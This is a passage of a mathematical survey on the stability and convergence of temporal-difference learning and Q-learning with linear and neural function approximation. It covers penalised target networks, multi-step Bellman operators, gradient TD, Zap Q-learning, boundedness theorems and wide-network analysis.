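Scaling down the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the equation also scales down the discount factor. With 1,000 pairs and $\eta = 0.001$, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes 0.45. A reward ten steps away is then multiplied by 0.0003 instead of 0.35, so the agent may well prefer a different policy.

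### A penalty combined with a target network

Zhang and colleagues combine the penalty with a target network that moves slowly. For a fixed $\bar w$ the inner loop is now ridge regression, with solution $(\Sigma+\eta I)^{-1}X^\top D\,TQ_{\bar w}$. Ridge regression responds only weakly to a change in its labels. In a direction where the weighted features have strength $\sigma$, it multiplies the change by $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\eta)$, which is at most $1/(2\sqrt\eta)$. For the evaluation of a fixed policy, the map from $\bar w$ to the inner solution is therefore a contraction if

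$$\|X\| < \frac{2\sqrt\eta}{\gamma\,\|P\|_D},$$

where $\|P\|_D$ is the largest factor by which $P$ can stretch the weighted norm. This restores the contraction in the outer loop that a target network alone lacks. Zhang and colleagues remark that one can meet the condition by scaling the features down. That is a larger penalty in disguise, since halving every feature has the same effect on the fitted values as quadrupling $\eta$.

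Their target update uses two balls, the second smaller than the first:

$$\bar w \leftarrow \Gamma_{R_1}\big(\bar w + \beta\,[\,\Gamma_{R_2}(w) - \bar w\,]\big), \qquad R_2 < R_1.$$

For $\beta \le 1$, the point passed to the outer projection is a weighted average of two points in the larger ball, so it stays in that ball. The outer projection therefore never changes it, and the boundary term disappears. The two-line boundedness proof for tables then applies to the target parameters. The smaller ball must still be large enough to contain every solution of the inner regression.

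For policy evaluation, the algorithm provably converges with probability 1 under any data distribution that covers all state-action pairs, and the error of its limit is bounded. The bound has one term for what the features cannot represent and another proportional to $\eta\,\|Q^\pi\|$. The second term cannot be made small, because the contraction condition keeps $\eta$ above a multiple of $\|X\|^2$. With $n$ state-action pairs and $\gamma = 0.9$, that condition makes the second term larger than $1.3\,n^{2.5}\,\|Q^\pi\|$, whereas estimating zero for every pair gives an error of only $\|Q^\pi\|$.

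The theorem is still useful because no finite bound exists without a penalty. In 2011, J. Zico Kolter constructed a two-state example in which the solution of the projected Bellman equation can be arbitrarily bad, even though the features represent the true values almost exactly. Zhang and colleagues computed the penalised solutions for this example. Without a penalty, the error becomes extremely large when about 71% of the data come from one of the states. It still rises sharply with $\eta = 0.01$, but stays moderate with 0.02 or 0.03.

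For control, they prove convergence to the only solution inside the larger ball, again if the features are small enough. They allow the behaviour policy to change smoothly with $\bar w$. The theorem does not bound the error.

"Regularised" can also describe the decision process rather than the weights. Xi, Garcia and Momčilović (2024) use it this way in *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, where they regularise the decision process as soft Q-learning does. They note that the projected operator is still not a contraction in any norm. To obtain a finite-time guarantee, they rewrite the task as two nested optimisation problems, one for Bellman's condition and one for the projection, and solve both in a single loop.

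### Applying the operator several times before projecting

The maximum norm and the weighted norm disagree by a limited amount. If $d_{\min}$ is the smallest weight in $D$, then

$$\|Q\|_D \le \|Q\|_\infty \le \frac{\|Q\|_D}{\sqrt{d_{\min}}}.$$

Carvalho, Santos and Melo (2023), in *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation*, exploit this by applying $T$ several times before each projection. $T^n$ contracts by $\gamma^n$ in the maximum norm, and one pays for the change of norm only once:

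$$\|\Pi T^nQ - \Pi T^nQ'\|_D \le \|T^nQ - T^nQ'\|_\infty \le \gamma^n\|Q-Q'\|_\infty \le \frac{\gamma^n}{\sqrt{d_{\min}}}\,\|Q-Q'\|_D.$$

For large enough $n$ the last factor is below one. The equation $Q = \Pi T^nQ$ then has exactly one solution, and small noisy steps reach it by the same argument as for on-policy TD. (Carvalho and colleagues use a looser constant. Their boundedness lemma also drops the bootstrapped term from the scaled flow, where only the rewards vanish, but the contraction of $T^n$ closes the gap.)

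This device doesn't distort the answer the way a penalty does. $Q^*$ satisfies $T^nQ^* = Q^*$ for every $n$, so the triangle inequality bounds the error of the solution by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n/\sqrt{d_{\min}}}\,\|Q^* - \Pi Q^*\|_D,$$

which approaches the smallest possible error as $n$ grows.

In the two-state chain with equal visits and $\gamma = 0.9$, the mean update becomes $0.5(6\gamma^n - 5)w$. This is $+0.2w$ for $n = 1$, $-0.07w$ for $n = 2$ and $-0.53w$ for $n = 4$. The general bound requires $n = 4$, and Carvalho and colleagues report that their simulation also needed $n = 4$. By the formula, $n = 2$ is stable too, but with their step size of 0.01 the parameter would take about 1,000 updates to halve.

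With $d_{\min} = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound requires $n = 33$. The target must try every action at every step of the look-ahead, so with two actions it must evaluate $2^{33}$ sequences, more than eight billion. The look-ahead also needs a simulator or a learned model. If transitions are random, one sampled successor per action is not enough, because the average of a maximum exceeds the maximum of the averages, which makes the target too high. But the bound is pessimistic. On the cart-pole task, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Carvalho and colleagues found that ordinary Q-learning failed but $n = 2$ succeeded.

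### Descent on the Bellman error

A different way to get a proof is to give up contraction and minimise something. The TD update isn't the gradient of any fixed error, because it ignores the effect of $w$ on the target. Leemon Baird proposed in 1995 to include that effect. With $\bar\delta(s)$ for the average TD error at state $s$, the residual-gradient method descends on $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\bar\delta(s)^2]$:

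$$\dot w = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\bar\delta(s)\,\big(x(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[x(s')\,|\,s]\big)\Big].$$

The objective decreases along the flow for any data distribution, so it serves as the Lyapunov function. In the two-state chain with equal visits, the errors at A and B are $0.8w$ and $-0.2w$, and the mean update is $-0.34w$, compared with $+0.2w$ under TD.

The gradient of the squared Bellman error is hard to estimate because it is a product of two averages over the successor state, and an agent sees only one successor per visit. This is called the double-sampling problem. Using the same $s'$ in both factors gives the average of the product, which differs from the product of the averages by a covariance. This naive method in effect minimises $\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$, which equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the TD error, so it distorts the values to reduce that variance.

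A textbook example shows that the distortion occurs even with a table. State S leads to G or H with equal probability and reward 0. The episode then ends, with reward 1 from G or 0 from H. Without discounting, the true values of S, G and H are ½, 1 and 0, but the naive method converges to ½, ¾ and ¼. Moving the values of G and H closer together reduces the error at S by more than it increases the errors at G and H. TD gets all three values right. Sampling two independent successors from the same state would correct the naive method's estimate, but this usually requires a simulator.

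Gradient TD methods, which Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2009, avoid the problem with a second weight vector. They minimise the projected Bellman error, which for linear TD with mean flow $Aw + b$ is

$$\|\Pi T^\pi V_w - V_w\|_D^2 = (Aw+b)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(Aw+b).$$

The second vector $u$ estimates $\Sigma^{-1}(Aw+b)$ by regressing the TD error on the features, usually with larger steps:

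$$u \leftarrow u + \beta\,(\delta - x^\top u)\,x, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(x - \gamma x')\,(x^\top u).$$

Since $u$ summarises many earlier samples, the current successor $x'$ enters the update of $w$ only once. The mean flow is $\dot w = -A^\top\Sigma^{-1}(Aw+b)$. Its matrix $-A^\top\Sigma^{-1}A$ is negative definite whenever $A$ is invertible, so stability no longer depends on the signs of the eigenvalues of $A$, as it did for off-policy TD.

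The sizes of $A$ and $\Sigma$ still affect the speed of convergence. In the two-state chain, $A = 0.2$ and $\Sigma = 2.5$, so the mean update is $-0.016w$, about twenty times slower than the residual gradient. The limit is also the same projected Bellman solution, which can be arbitrarily bad, as in Kolter's example.

The objective is no longer convex when the target contains a maximum. Greedy-GQ, which Hamid Maei and colleagues published in 2010, extends gradient TD to control, but it is guaranteed to converge only to a stationary point of the projected Bellman error. Such a point may not solve the projected Bellman equation. In the one-state problem with features 1 and 2, the mean update is $1.5 + 0.2w$ for positive $w$ and $1.5 - 1.15w$ for negative $w$. Its square is smallest at $w = 0$, so descent ends there. Both estimated values are then 0, although the true values are 10.

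### A matrix gain

Zap Q-learning, which Adithya Devraj and Sean Meyn introduced in 2017, replaces the scalar step with a matrix, as in Newton's method. Let $h(w)$ be the mean update and $A(w)$ its matrix of derivatives. The ideal flow is

$$\dot w = -A(w)^{-1}h(w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,h(w) = A(w)\,\dot w = -h(w).$$

The mean update therefore decays as $e^{-t}$ along the path, and $\|h(w)\|$ is a Lyapunov function. The argument works without a contraction or a particular sign for $A$. In the two-state chain the flow is $\dot w = -w$, compared with $\dot w = -0.016w$ for gradient TD.

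The algorithm estimates $A$ from samples with faster steps than those for $w$:

$$\hat A \leftarrow \hat A + \beta\,\big[\,x\,(\gamma x' - x)^\top - \hat A\,\big], \qquad w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\hat A^{-1}\delta\,x,$$

where $x'$ now belongs to the greedy action at the successor state. With $d$ features it stores $d^2$ numbers and solves a $d \times d$ linear system at every step, which is affordable for a hundred features and hopeless for a large neural network.

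The argument also fails where $A$ is singular. In the two-state chain this happens at $\gamma = 5/6$, where gradient TD stops moving. When the target includes a maximum, $A(w)$ jumps whenever the greedy action changes. In the one-state problem the slope is $0.2$ for positive $w$ and $-1.15$ for negative $w$, so the ideal flow moves towards zero from both sides and cannot continue past it. The mean update at zero is still 1.5 because the equation has no solution, so a better search direction would not help.

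## Boundedness proved for the unmodified algorithm

A theorem about a projected or penalised algorithm doesn't show whether plain TD or plain Q-learning stays bounded. Many convergence theorems assume that the iterates stay bounded, which is harmless for a table but can assume away the whole difficulty with features. In the one-state problem with features 1 and 2, $\gamma = 0.9$ and reward −1, every run that stays bounded converges to the negative solution, so a theorem that assumes boundedness is true, but the mean flow diverges to infinity from any start above the positive solution. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, treats boundedness as the only property left to prove once the mean flow has a globally stable solution.

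### How the scaled mean flow works

The general tool is the Borkar–Meyn test described earlier, which asks whether the flow of the scaled mean update

$$h_\infty(w) = \lim_{c\to\infty}\frac{h(cw)}{c},$$

leads to the origin. The reason it works is a rescaling argument. Suppose the parameter has grown to length $c$. Divide the path by $c$, so that it starts at length 1, and follow it for a fixed stretch of flow time. The rescaled path obeys $h(cw)/c$, which is close to $h_\infty$. Dividing by $c$ also keeps the variance of the noise bounded, because that variance grows at most like $c^2$. The squared step sizes have a finite sum, so the noise that accumulates over a late stretch tends to zero. If the flow of $h_\infty$ takes every unit vector to a length below ¼ by the end of the stretch, the actual path ends it shorter than $c/2$. It can't do much harm in between, since a Lipschitz $h$ limits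 the growth within one stretch to a fixed factor. The parameter therefore comes back every time it gets large.

In the one-state problem with random actions, $h_\infty(w)$ is $0.2w$ for positive $w$ and $-1.15w$ for negative $w$. The test fails for every reward, because the scaling removes the reward. If the agent instead acts greedily except in a share $\varepsilon$ of steps, when it picks an action at random, the slopes become $-0.4 + 0.6\varepsilon$ for positive $w$ and $-0.1 - 1.05\varepsilon$ for negative $w$. The flow of $h_\infty$ then leads to the origin for every $\varepsilon$ below ⅔. The results on control below rely on this effect of acting mostly greedily, although a greedy policy jumps at $w = 0$ and so breaks the theorem's Lipschitz condition.

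An equivalent test is whether some Lyapunov function $V$ falls at a rate of at least $\delta V$ whenever the parameter lies outside some ball. Meyn shows that if $V$ is also convex and grows without limit in every direction, then $h(w) = 0$ has a solution. A small step along $h$ maps a large convex set into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem the step has a fixed point, and $h$ is zero there. The same inequality on $V$ can therefore be used to prove both that the iterates are bounded and that a solution exists.

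The original test assumes noise with mean zero given the past. Data from a single trajectory violate this assumption, so the results below rely on later extensions of the test.

### Policy evaluation without a ball

For on-policy linear TD, $h_\infty(w) = Aw$ with $A$ negative definite, so boundedness in the long run is not in doubt. The open question concerned finite time. Jalaj Bhandari, Daniel Russo and Raghav Singal raised it in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, where the earlier bound on $A$ takes the form

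$$(w^*-w)^\top h(w) \ge (1-\gamma)\,\|V_w - V_{w^*}\|_D^2.$$

This inequality gives two convergence rates. For the first, note that the right-hand side is at least $(1-\gamma)\lambda_{\min}\|w-w^*\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is again the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance $\Sigma$. The error then shrinks by a fixed factor per step, and with suitable decreasing step sizes the squared error after $T$ samples is of order $1/T$. This "fast" rate becomes useless as $\lambda_{\min}$ approaches zero. The second rate comes from leaving the right-hand side in terms of values and summing it over time. The sum is at most the starting distance plus the effect of the noise, so the average parameter has a small value error. This "robust" rate is only of order $1/\sqrt T$, but it does not involve $\lambda_{\min}$.

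When the data came from a trajectory, Bhandari and colleagues needed projection onto a ball in both cases to limit the size of the updates. They guessed that further regularity conditions would make the projection unnecessary.

Srikant and Ying (2019), in *Finite-Time Error Bounds For Linear Stochastic Approximation and TD Learning*, removed the ball for the fast rate. They choose a positive definite matrix $P$ with $A^\top P + PA = -I$ and use the Lyapunov function $W(w) = (w-w^*)^\top P(w-w^*)$. Along the mean flow, $W$ falls at the rate $\|w-w^*\|^2$. To handle the dependence between samples, they condition on the situation $\tau$ steps earlier, where $\tau$ is the time the chain takes to forget its state to within the accuracy $\alpha$. For a constant step $\alpha$ this gives

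$$\mathbb{E}\,W_{t+1} \le \Big(1 - \frac{0.9\,\alpha}{p_{\max}}\Big)\mathbb{E}\,W_t + C\alpha^2\tau,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $P$. Noise that grows with the parameter contributes a term of order $\alpha^2\tau\|w-w^*\|^2$, and the inward drift contributes $-\alpha\|w-w^*\|^2$. For small $\alpha$ the drift wins, so nothing has to hold the parameter in place. The error falls geometrically to a level of order $\alpha\tau$.

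The theorem can require a very small step size. For TD, $p_{\max}$ can be as large as $1/(2(1-\gamma)\lambda_{\min})$, which is 5,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$. At that value, the step size must be below $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, even if each state of the chain is independent of the last. The user also does not know $\lambda_{\min}$, which is needed to calculate this bound on $p_{\max}$.

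A bound on the mean square also allows very large values on rare runs. An example is the two-state chain with features 1 and 2, zero rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, with samples drawn independently, a fifth of them from A. A sample from A multiplies $w$ by $1 + 0.8\alpha$ and one from B by $1 - 0.4\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the mean square shrinks by 3% per step, but the 13th moment grows by 1.4% per step because of rare runs with long streaks of A. Srikant and Ying find more generally that, for a fixed step, moments of high enough order can be infinite in the long run. With $\alpha = 2$ even the mean square grows, by 38% per step, although $w$ tends to zero with probability 1. Boundedness with probability 1 and boundedness in mean square are therefore separate claims, and for control two different papers prove them.

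### A bound that sustains itself

Lee and Orabona (2025) first proved the robust rate without projection onto a ball, in *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They illustrate why it matters with two states that appear equally often in the data and have feature vectors $(e, 1)$ and $(-e, 1)$. The smallest eigenvalue is $e^2$. With $e = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the fast bound becomes better only after about ten billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

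Without the help of $\lambda_{\min}$, the difficulty is a vicious circle. An update can be as long as $x_{\max}r_{\max} + 2x_{\max}^2\|w\|$, so a large parameter allows a large update, which may produce a larger parameter. Lee and Orabona break the circle with the step size

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{m\,x_{\max}^2\,\log T\,\log(t+3)\,\sqrt{t+1}},$$

where $T$ is the planned number of samples and $m$ is a constant. The usual choice would be $1/\sqrt{t+1}$ or $1/\sqrt T$, so the change is a matter of logarithms.

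In outline, the proof runs as follows. Start from $w_0 = 0$, expand $\|w_t - w^*\|^2$ step by step, and add everything up. The terms from the mean update are never positive, by the inequality above, and the proof simply drops them. What remains is the starting distance $\|w^*\|^2$, the squared updates, and the bias from dependent samples. Write $N$ for the larger of $r_{\max}^2/x_{\max}^2$ and $\|w^*\|^2$, and $M$ for the largest value of $\mathbb{E}\|w_i\|^2$ over all earlier steps. Then

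$$\mathbb{E}\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le N + \frac{K}{m}\,(M + 2N),$$

where $K$ collects numerical constants. The factor $K$ stays finite however long the run, because the sum of $1/\big((t+1)\log^2(t+3)\big)$ converges. Without the factor $\log(t+3)$ in the step size, that sum would grow like $\log T$. The other factor, $\log T$, pays for the dependence between samples, since the proof has to look back a number of steps of that order.

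Now suppose that $M \le \rho^2 N$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|w_t\|^2} \le \sqrt N\,\Big(1 + \sqrt{1 + a(\rho^2+2)}\Big), \qquad a = \frac Km.$$

If the right-hand side is at most $\rho\sqrt N$, the bound passes on to the next step and the induction closes. Solving for $\rho$ gives

$$\rho = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+2a(1-a)}}{1-a},$$

which exists whenever $m > K$, approaches 2 for large $m$, and blows up as $m$ falls towards $K$. The theorem of Lee and Orabona has the same shape. For $m$ above $15 + 18\sqrt2 \approx 40.5$ and all $t \le T$,

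$$\mathbb{E}\|w_t\|^2 \le \rho_m^2\,\max\Big\{\frac{r_{\max}^2}{x_{\max}^2},\ \|w^*\|^2\Big\},$$

with a multiplier $\rho_m$ that tends to 2 for large $m$ and depends on neither $\lambda_{\min}$ nor $\gamma$.

A contraction proof, such as the one central to Chen and Maguluri's survey, shows that each step multiplies the expected error by a factor below one, which also implies boundedness. The self-bounding proof uses no such factor. It requires only that the mean update not point outwards, and the bound holds because the total growth over the run is finite. The argument resembles the tabular induction, but its bound holds in expectation rather than on every run, and only up to the planned $T$. Proving convergence takes a second pass, which restores the dropped terms and shows that the averaged parameter has a squared value error of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

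The theorem's constants make the step sizes very small. With features of length at most 1 and $m = 40.5$, the first million step sizes add up to about 0.3, so the mean flow has run for only 0.3 units of time and the estimate has hardly left its starting point. Lee and Orabona call the threshold conservative and advise against using it for tuning, though in their simulations the parameters did explode when $m$ was much too small. The theorem also needs $\log T \ge 2/\log^3(1/\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is the factor by which the chain's dependence on its past state shrinks per step. This means about 400 samples for $\zeta = 0.5$, but more than $10^{742}$ for $\zeta = 0.9$. Lee and Orabona argue that earlier robust bounds have a hidden requirement of this kind, and that only step sizes that depend on $\zeta$ avoid it. Their proof still shows that, in principle, neither a ball nor an extra regularity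 condition is necessary.

### Keeping Q-learning nearly on-policy

For Q-learning, even the mean flow may point outwards, so handling the noise carefully is not enough to prove boundedness. The greedy version of the one-state example suggests making the agent act almost greedily. The next action it takes is then almost always one that attains the maximum in the target, so Q-learning nearly coincides with on-policy TD.

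The policy has to be smooth as well. An $\varepsilon$-greedy policy jumps. A softmax with a fixed inverse temperature is smooth, but it sharpens as the parameters grow, so that $h$ still fails to be Lipschitz far from the origin. The tamed Gibbs policy avoids both problems:

$$\mu_w(a|s) = \varepsilon\,\nu(a) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{\kappa_w Q_w(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\kappa_w Q_w(s,b)}}, \qquad \kappa_w = \frac{\kappa_0}{\|w\|} \ \text{ for } \|w\| \ge 1.$$

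Here $\nu$ is a fixed exploration distribution, and $\kappa_w$ is at least $\kappa_0/2$ inside the unit ball. When $w$ is long, doubling it doubles the values and halves $\kappa_w$, so the action probabilities depend only on the direction of $w$. The policy therefore changes more slowly with $w$ as $\|w\|$ grows, which offsets the growing updates and makes $h$ Lipschitz.

The central inequality says that for such a policy the mean update points inwards at large $w$. Write $h(w) = A(w)w + b(w)$, where $b(w)$ contains the rewards and stays bounded, and let $\|\cdot\|_D$ use the stationary frequencies of $\mu_w$. At a successor state $s'$, let $u$ be the average of $Q_w$ under the softmax part of the policy and $n$ its average under $\nu$. The maximum then splits into three parts:

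$$\max_{a'}Q_w(s',a') = \big[(1-\varepsilon)u + \varepsilon n\big] + \varepsilon(u-n) + \Big(\max_{a'}Q_w(s',a') - u\Big).$$

Multiply each part by $\gamma\,Q_w(s,a)$ and average over the data.

- The square bracket is what SARSA would use, the average under the policy the agent follows. By Jensen's inequality and stationarity it contributes at most $\gamma\|Q_w\|_D^2$.
- The exploration part contributes at most $\gamma\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}\;\|Q_w\|_D^2$. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because $(1-\varepsilon)\|u\|^2 + \varepsilon\|n\|^2 \le \|Q_w\|_D^2$.
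- The last part is the softmax's shortfall from the maximum. With $k$ actions the entropy of a softmax is at most $\log k$, which keeps the shortfall below $\log k/\kappa_w = \|w\|\log k/\kappa_0$.

Subtracting $\|Q_w\|_D^2$ for the current estimate gives

$$w^\top A(w)w \le -\Big[1-\gamma-\gamma\sqrt{\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\,\Big]\|Q_w\|_D^2 + \frac{\gamma\log k}{\kappa_0}\,\|w\|\,\|Q_w\|_D.$$

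Exploration guarantees that $\|Q_w\|_D^2 \ge \lambda\|w\|^2$ for some $\lambda > 0$ that does not depend on $w$. If the bracket is positive and $\kappa_0$ is large enough, there are constants $\beta > 0$ and $C$ with

$$w^\top h(w) \le -\beta\|w\|^2 + C\|w\|,$$

and the flow moves inwards whenever $\|w\| > C/\beta$. The bracket is positive exactly when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2+\gamma^2}.$$

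### What Meyn proved

Meyn, in *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), derived an inequality of this kind and used it to prove two results for linear Q-learning with an unchanged update. The parameters eventually stay, with probability 1, within a fixed bound that does not depend on where they start, and the projected Bellman equation for this behaviour policy has at least one solution. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, the usual decreasing step sizes, $\varepsilon$ below the limit above, and $\kappa_0$ above a level that depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$. It also assumes that choosing every action at random from $\nu$ gives an aperiodic Markov chain with a single stationary distribution, under which the features are linearly independent.

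The limit on $\varepsilon$ is small, at 0.012 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.0001 for $\gamma = 0.99$. It comes from the maximum over next actions alone, since Meyn shows that a SARSA-like variant, which samples the next action from the policy, stays bounded for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The limit is sufficient but not necessary, because any $\varepsilon$ up to ⅔ worked in the one-state problem.

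The bound can be very large. For a table with one state, two actions, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the less attractive action is chosen in about 0.25% of steps. This makes $\lambda$ about 0.0025 and $\beta$ about 0.00009, so the flow is guaranteed to point inwards only beyond a length of about 11,000. The tabular induction shows that every entry stays within 10. The inequality gives a much looser bound, but it is valuable because it applies to any linearly independent features.

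Meyn also tried $\varepsilon$-greedy Q-learning on a version of Baird's example with two actions. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the estimates converged at $\gamma = 0.95$ and diverged at $\gamma = 0.99$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ restored convergence, but when $\varepsilon$ was very small, an eigenvalue of the linearised flow came close to zero, which makes learning slow.

The existence result extends to $\varepsilon$-greedy behaviour, but when several actions tie for the highest value, the solution may require choosing randomly among them with particular probabilities. In Lim and Lee's example, a jump in the policy removed the solution. Under Meyn's theorem, $w = 0$ is a solution in that example if the policy breaks the tie at that point in the right proportions, but a fixed rule for breaking ties would exclude it.

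### From probability 1 to mean square

Liu and colleagues complement the result with a bound on the mean square, which the almost-sure bound does not imply. They use the same behaviour policy with uniform exploration, again with a small $\varepsilon$ and a large $\kappa_0$, and step sizes $\alpha/(t+t_0)^z$ with ½ < $z$ ≤ 1 and a large $t_0$. The chain under uniformly random actions must be irreducible and aperiodic. For $z = 1$ they prove, from some time on,

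$$\mathbb{E}\|w_t\|^2 \le \frac{B_1}{(t+t_0)^{B_2\alpha}}\,\|w_0\|^2 + B_3.$$

The rate describes how fast the algorithm forgets its start. The constant $B_3$ does not shrink, however long the run.

Their main difficulty is that the policy, and with it the distribution of the data, changes as fast as the parameters do. They compare the real chain with an imaginary one whose policy stays frozen from a short time earlier. Over that time the parameters may move by an amount proportional to their length, but the tamed policy changes by an amount inversely proportional to it, so the two chains stay close. With the inward inequality, and $L_t$ for half the squared length of $w_t$, this leads to

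$$\mathbb{E}L_{t+1} \le (1-\beta\alpha_t+f_t)\,\mathbb{E}L_t + O(\alpha_t),$$

where $f_t$ is of the order of $\alpha_t^2$ times a squared logarithm. The last term has the same order as the shrinkage, so the two balance at a positive level.

For a table the same method reaches the optimum. Let $L_t$ now measure the squared distance to $Q^*$, in a smoothed version of the maximum norm. The recursion becomes

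$$\mathbb{E}L_{t+1} \le (1-C'\alpha_t+f_t)\,\mathbb{E}L_t + f_t,$$

and since $f_t/\alpha_t$ tends to zero, so does the error. For a table, as before, a change in the visit frequencies alters the speed of learning but not the solution. Linear features offer no such fixed reference point, because the projected solution depends on the frequencies, and there may be several. If there are two, no recursion of the tabular kind can hold for either, since the mean update also vanishes at the other. The tabular theorem is also easier on the policy. Any $\varepsilon > 0$ and an ordinary softmax will do, since the table stays bounded without help.

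Liu and colleagues also ran unmodified linear Q-learning on Baird's example with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\kappa_0 = 100$, and the weights stayed bounded over ten runs. This only weakly supports the theorem, because $\varepsilon$ is about a thousand times the limit in their lemma. In addition, every transition in the environment they describe leads to the seventh state, so a run without restarts would visit almost no other state.

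### Inside the ball

With a single parameter a bounded flow cannot cycle, which is how Mehta and Meyn get from boundedness to convergence.

With more parameters, two solutions may both attract the mean flow, as in their example with ideal features. This does not depend on a delicate coincidence, because Meyn shows that under $\varepsilon$-greedy behaviour with $\varepsilon$ below the limit, every solution at which no actions tie is stable, so the mean flow returns to it from anywhere nearby. When two such solutions exist, the starting point and the noise determine which one the algorithm approaches.

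From two dimensions on, the path need not settle at all. Consider the flow

$$\dot w = Jw - w + \frac{2w}{1+\|w\|^2},$$

where $J$ rotates the plane by 90 degrees. It satisfies the inward inequality with $\beta = C = 1$, and its only solution is the origin. But the length of $w$ increases below 1 and decreases above 1, so every path that starts elsewhere approaches the unit circle and goes round it forever. This flow does not come from a decision process, and it does not show that Q-learning cycles. It shows that the inward inequality cannot exclude a cycle. A convergence proof would need to know more about the mean update inside the ball, and Meyn leaves that problem open.

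## Neural networks

The stability proofs so far assume that the value function is linear in its parameters. Neural networks are nonlinear, and TD with a nonlinear approximator can diverge even on on-policy data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed this in the 1997 paper in which they proved that linear on-policy TD converges.

### A spiral with on-policy data

Their chain has three states in a ring. At each step it stays where it is or moves on to the next state, each with probability ½. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. The approximator has a single parameter $w$, and its three values always sum to zero, so the vector $V(w)$ lies in a plane. In that plane the transition matrix $P$ halves a vector and turns it by 60 degrees. Write $V^\perp$ for $V$ turned by 90 degrees in the same direction. The approximator obeys

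$$\frac{dV}{dw} = \varepsilon V + \frac{\sqrt3}{2}\,V^\perp$$

for a small $\varepsilon > 0$, so $V(w)$ traces a spiral that slowly widens as $w$ increases. The three states are equally frequent, and the mean flow of TD works out as

$$\dot w = \frac13\Big\langle \frac{dV}{dw},\, \gamma PV - V\Big\rangle = \frac13\Big[\frac{3\gamma}{8} - \varepsilon\Big(1-\frac\gamma4\Big)\Big]\|V\|^2.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is positive for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.43. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each full turn multiplies the values by 1.44, and because the speed grows with $\|V\|^2$, the flow reaches infinity in finite time. The flow should have decreased $w$ instead, since $V(w)$ tends to zero as $w$ goes to minus infinity.

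The Bellman operator is still a contraction in the spiral example. It shortens $V$ by 55% but also rotates it, and changing the parameter can reproduce only the rotation. In the linear case, the parameters can always move the values straight toward the solution, and the proof of negative definiteness takes the inner product of the TD error with this direction. On the spiral, the parameter can move the values only along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that leads to the solution.

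### Very wide networks are nearly linear

The main positive theorems concern networks so wide that this curvature hardly matters. Take a network with $m$ hidden neurons,

$$Q_w(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m c_i\,\max(0,\, w_i^\top z),$$

where $z$ encodes a state-action pair as a vector of length 1. The signs $c_i = \pm1$ stay fixed, and training changes only the weight vectors $w_i$, which start at random with length about 1.

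To change a value by 1, the neurons can share the work, so each has to move only by about $1/\sqrt m$. A neuron switches on or off at input $z$ only if $w_i^\top z$ changes sign, which takes a starting value within about $1/\sqrt m$ of zero. The share of such neurons vanishes as $m$ grows. The gradient therefore stays close to its initial value, and the network behaves like a linear model with the random features

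$$x(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\big(c_i\,\mathbf 1\{w_i(0)^\top z > 0\}\,z\big)_{i=1,\dots,m}.$$

As $m$ grows, the inner product of two such feature vectors tends to $z^\top z'\,(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. This limit is a neural tangent kernel, a concept Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. The kernel determines how much an update at one state-action pair changes the estimated value of another.

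The kernel does not bring back the tabular proof. Joshua Achiam, Ethan Knight and Pieter Abbeel worked out in 2019 when such an update still contracts in the maximum norm. If the data visit all pairs equally often and the steps are small, it is enough that for every pair $i$

$$(1+\gamma)\sum_{j\ne i}|K_{ij}| < (1-\gamma)\,K_{ii}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a state-action pair's kernel values with all other pairs may add up to at most 5% of its kernel value with itself. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, the kernel value between them is already one third of an input's value with itself. The theory of linear features applies to wide networks, including its failures with off-policy data.

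### The proof for neural TD

Qi Cai, Zhuoran Yang, Jason Lee and Zhaoran Wang formalised this picture as a theorem in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*. Their algorithm runs on-policy TD with the network above and projects the weights onto a ball of radius $B$ centred at the initial weights $w(0)$. The proof has three steps.

First, the ball limits the linearisation error. The network and its linear version differ only through neurons that have switched, and each contributes at most the distance its weights have moved, divided by $\sqrt m$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared difference is at most the share of switched neurons times $B^2$. If the inputs do not cluster around any hyperplane through the origin, that share is of order $B/\sqrt m$, so the squared error is of order $B^3/\sqrt m$.

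The second step applies the linear argument. The linear model has a solution $w^*$ of the projected Bellman equation inside the ball, and its values are unique because the composed operator contracts in the on-policy norm. Let $\Delta_t$ be the weighted distance between the linear model's values at $w_t$ and at $w^*$. With step size $\eta$, the averaged update satisfies

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2 \le \|w_t-w^*\|^2 - \big(2\eta(1-\gamma) - 8\eta^2\big)\Delta_t^2 + \text{linearisation error}.$$

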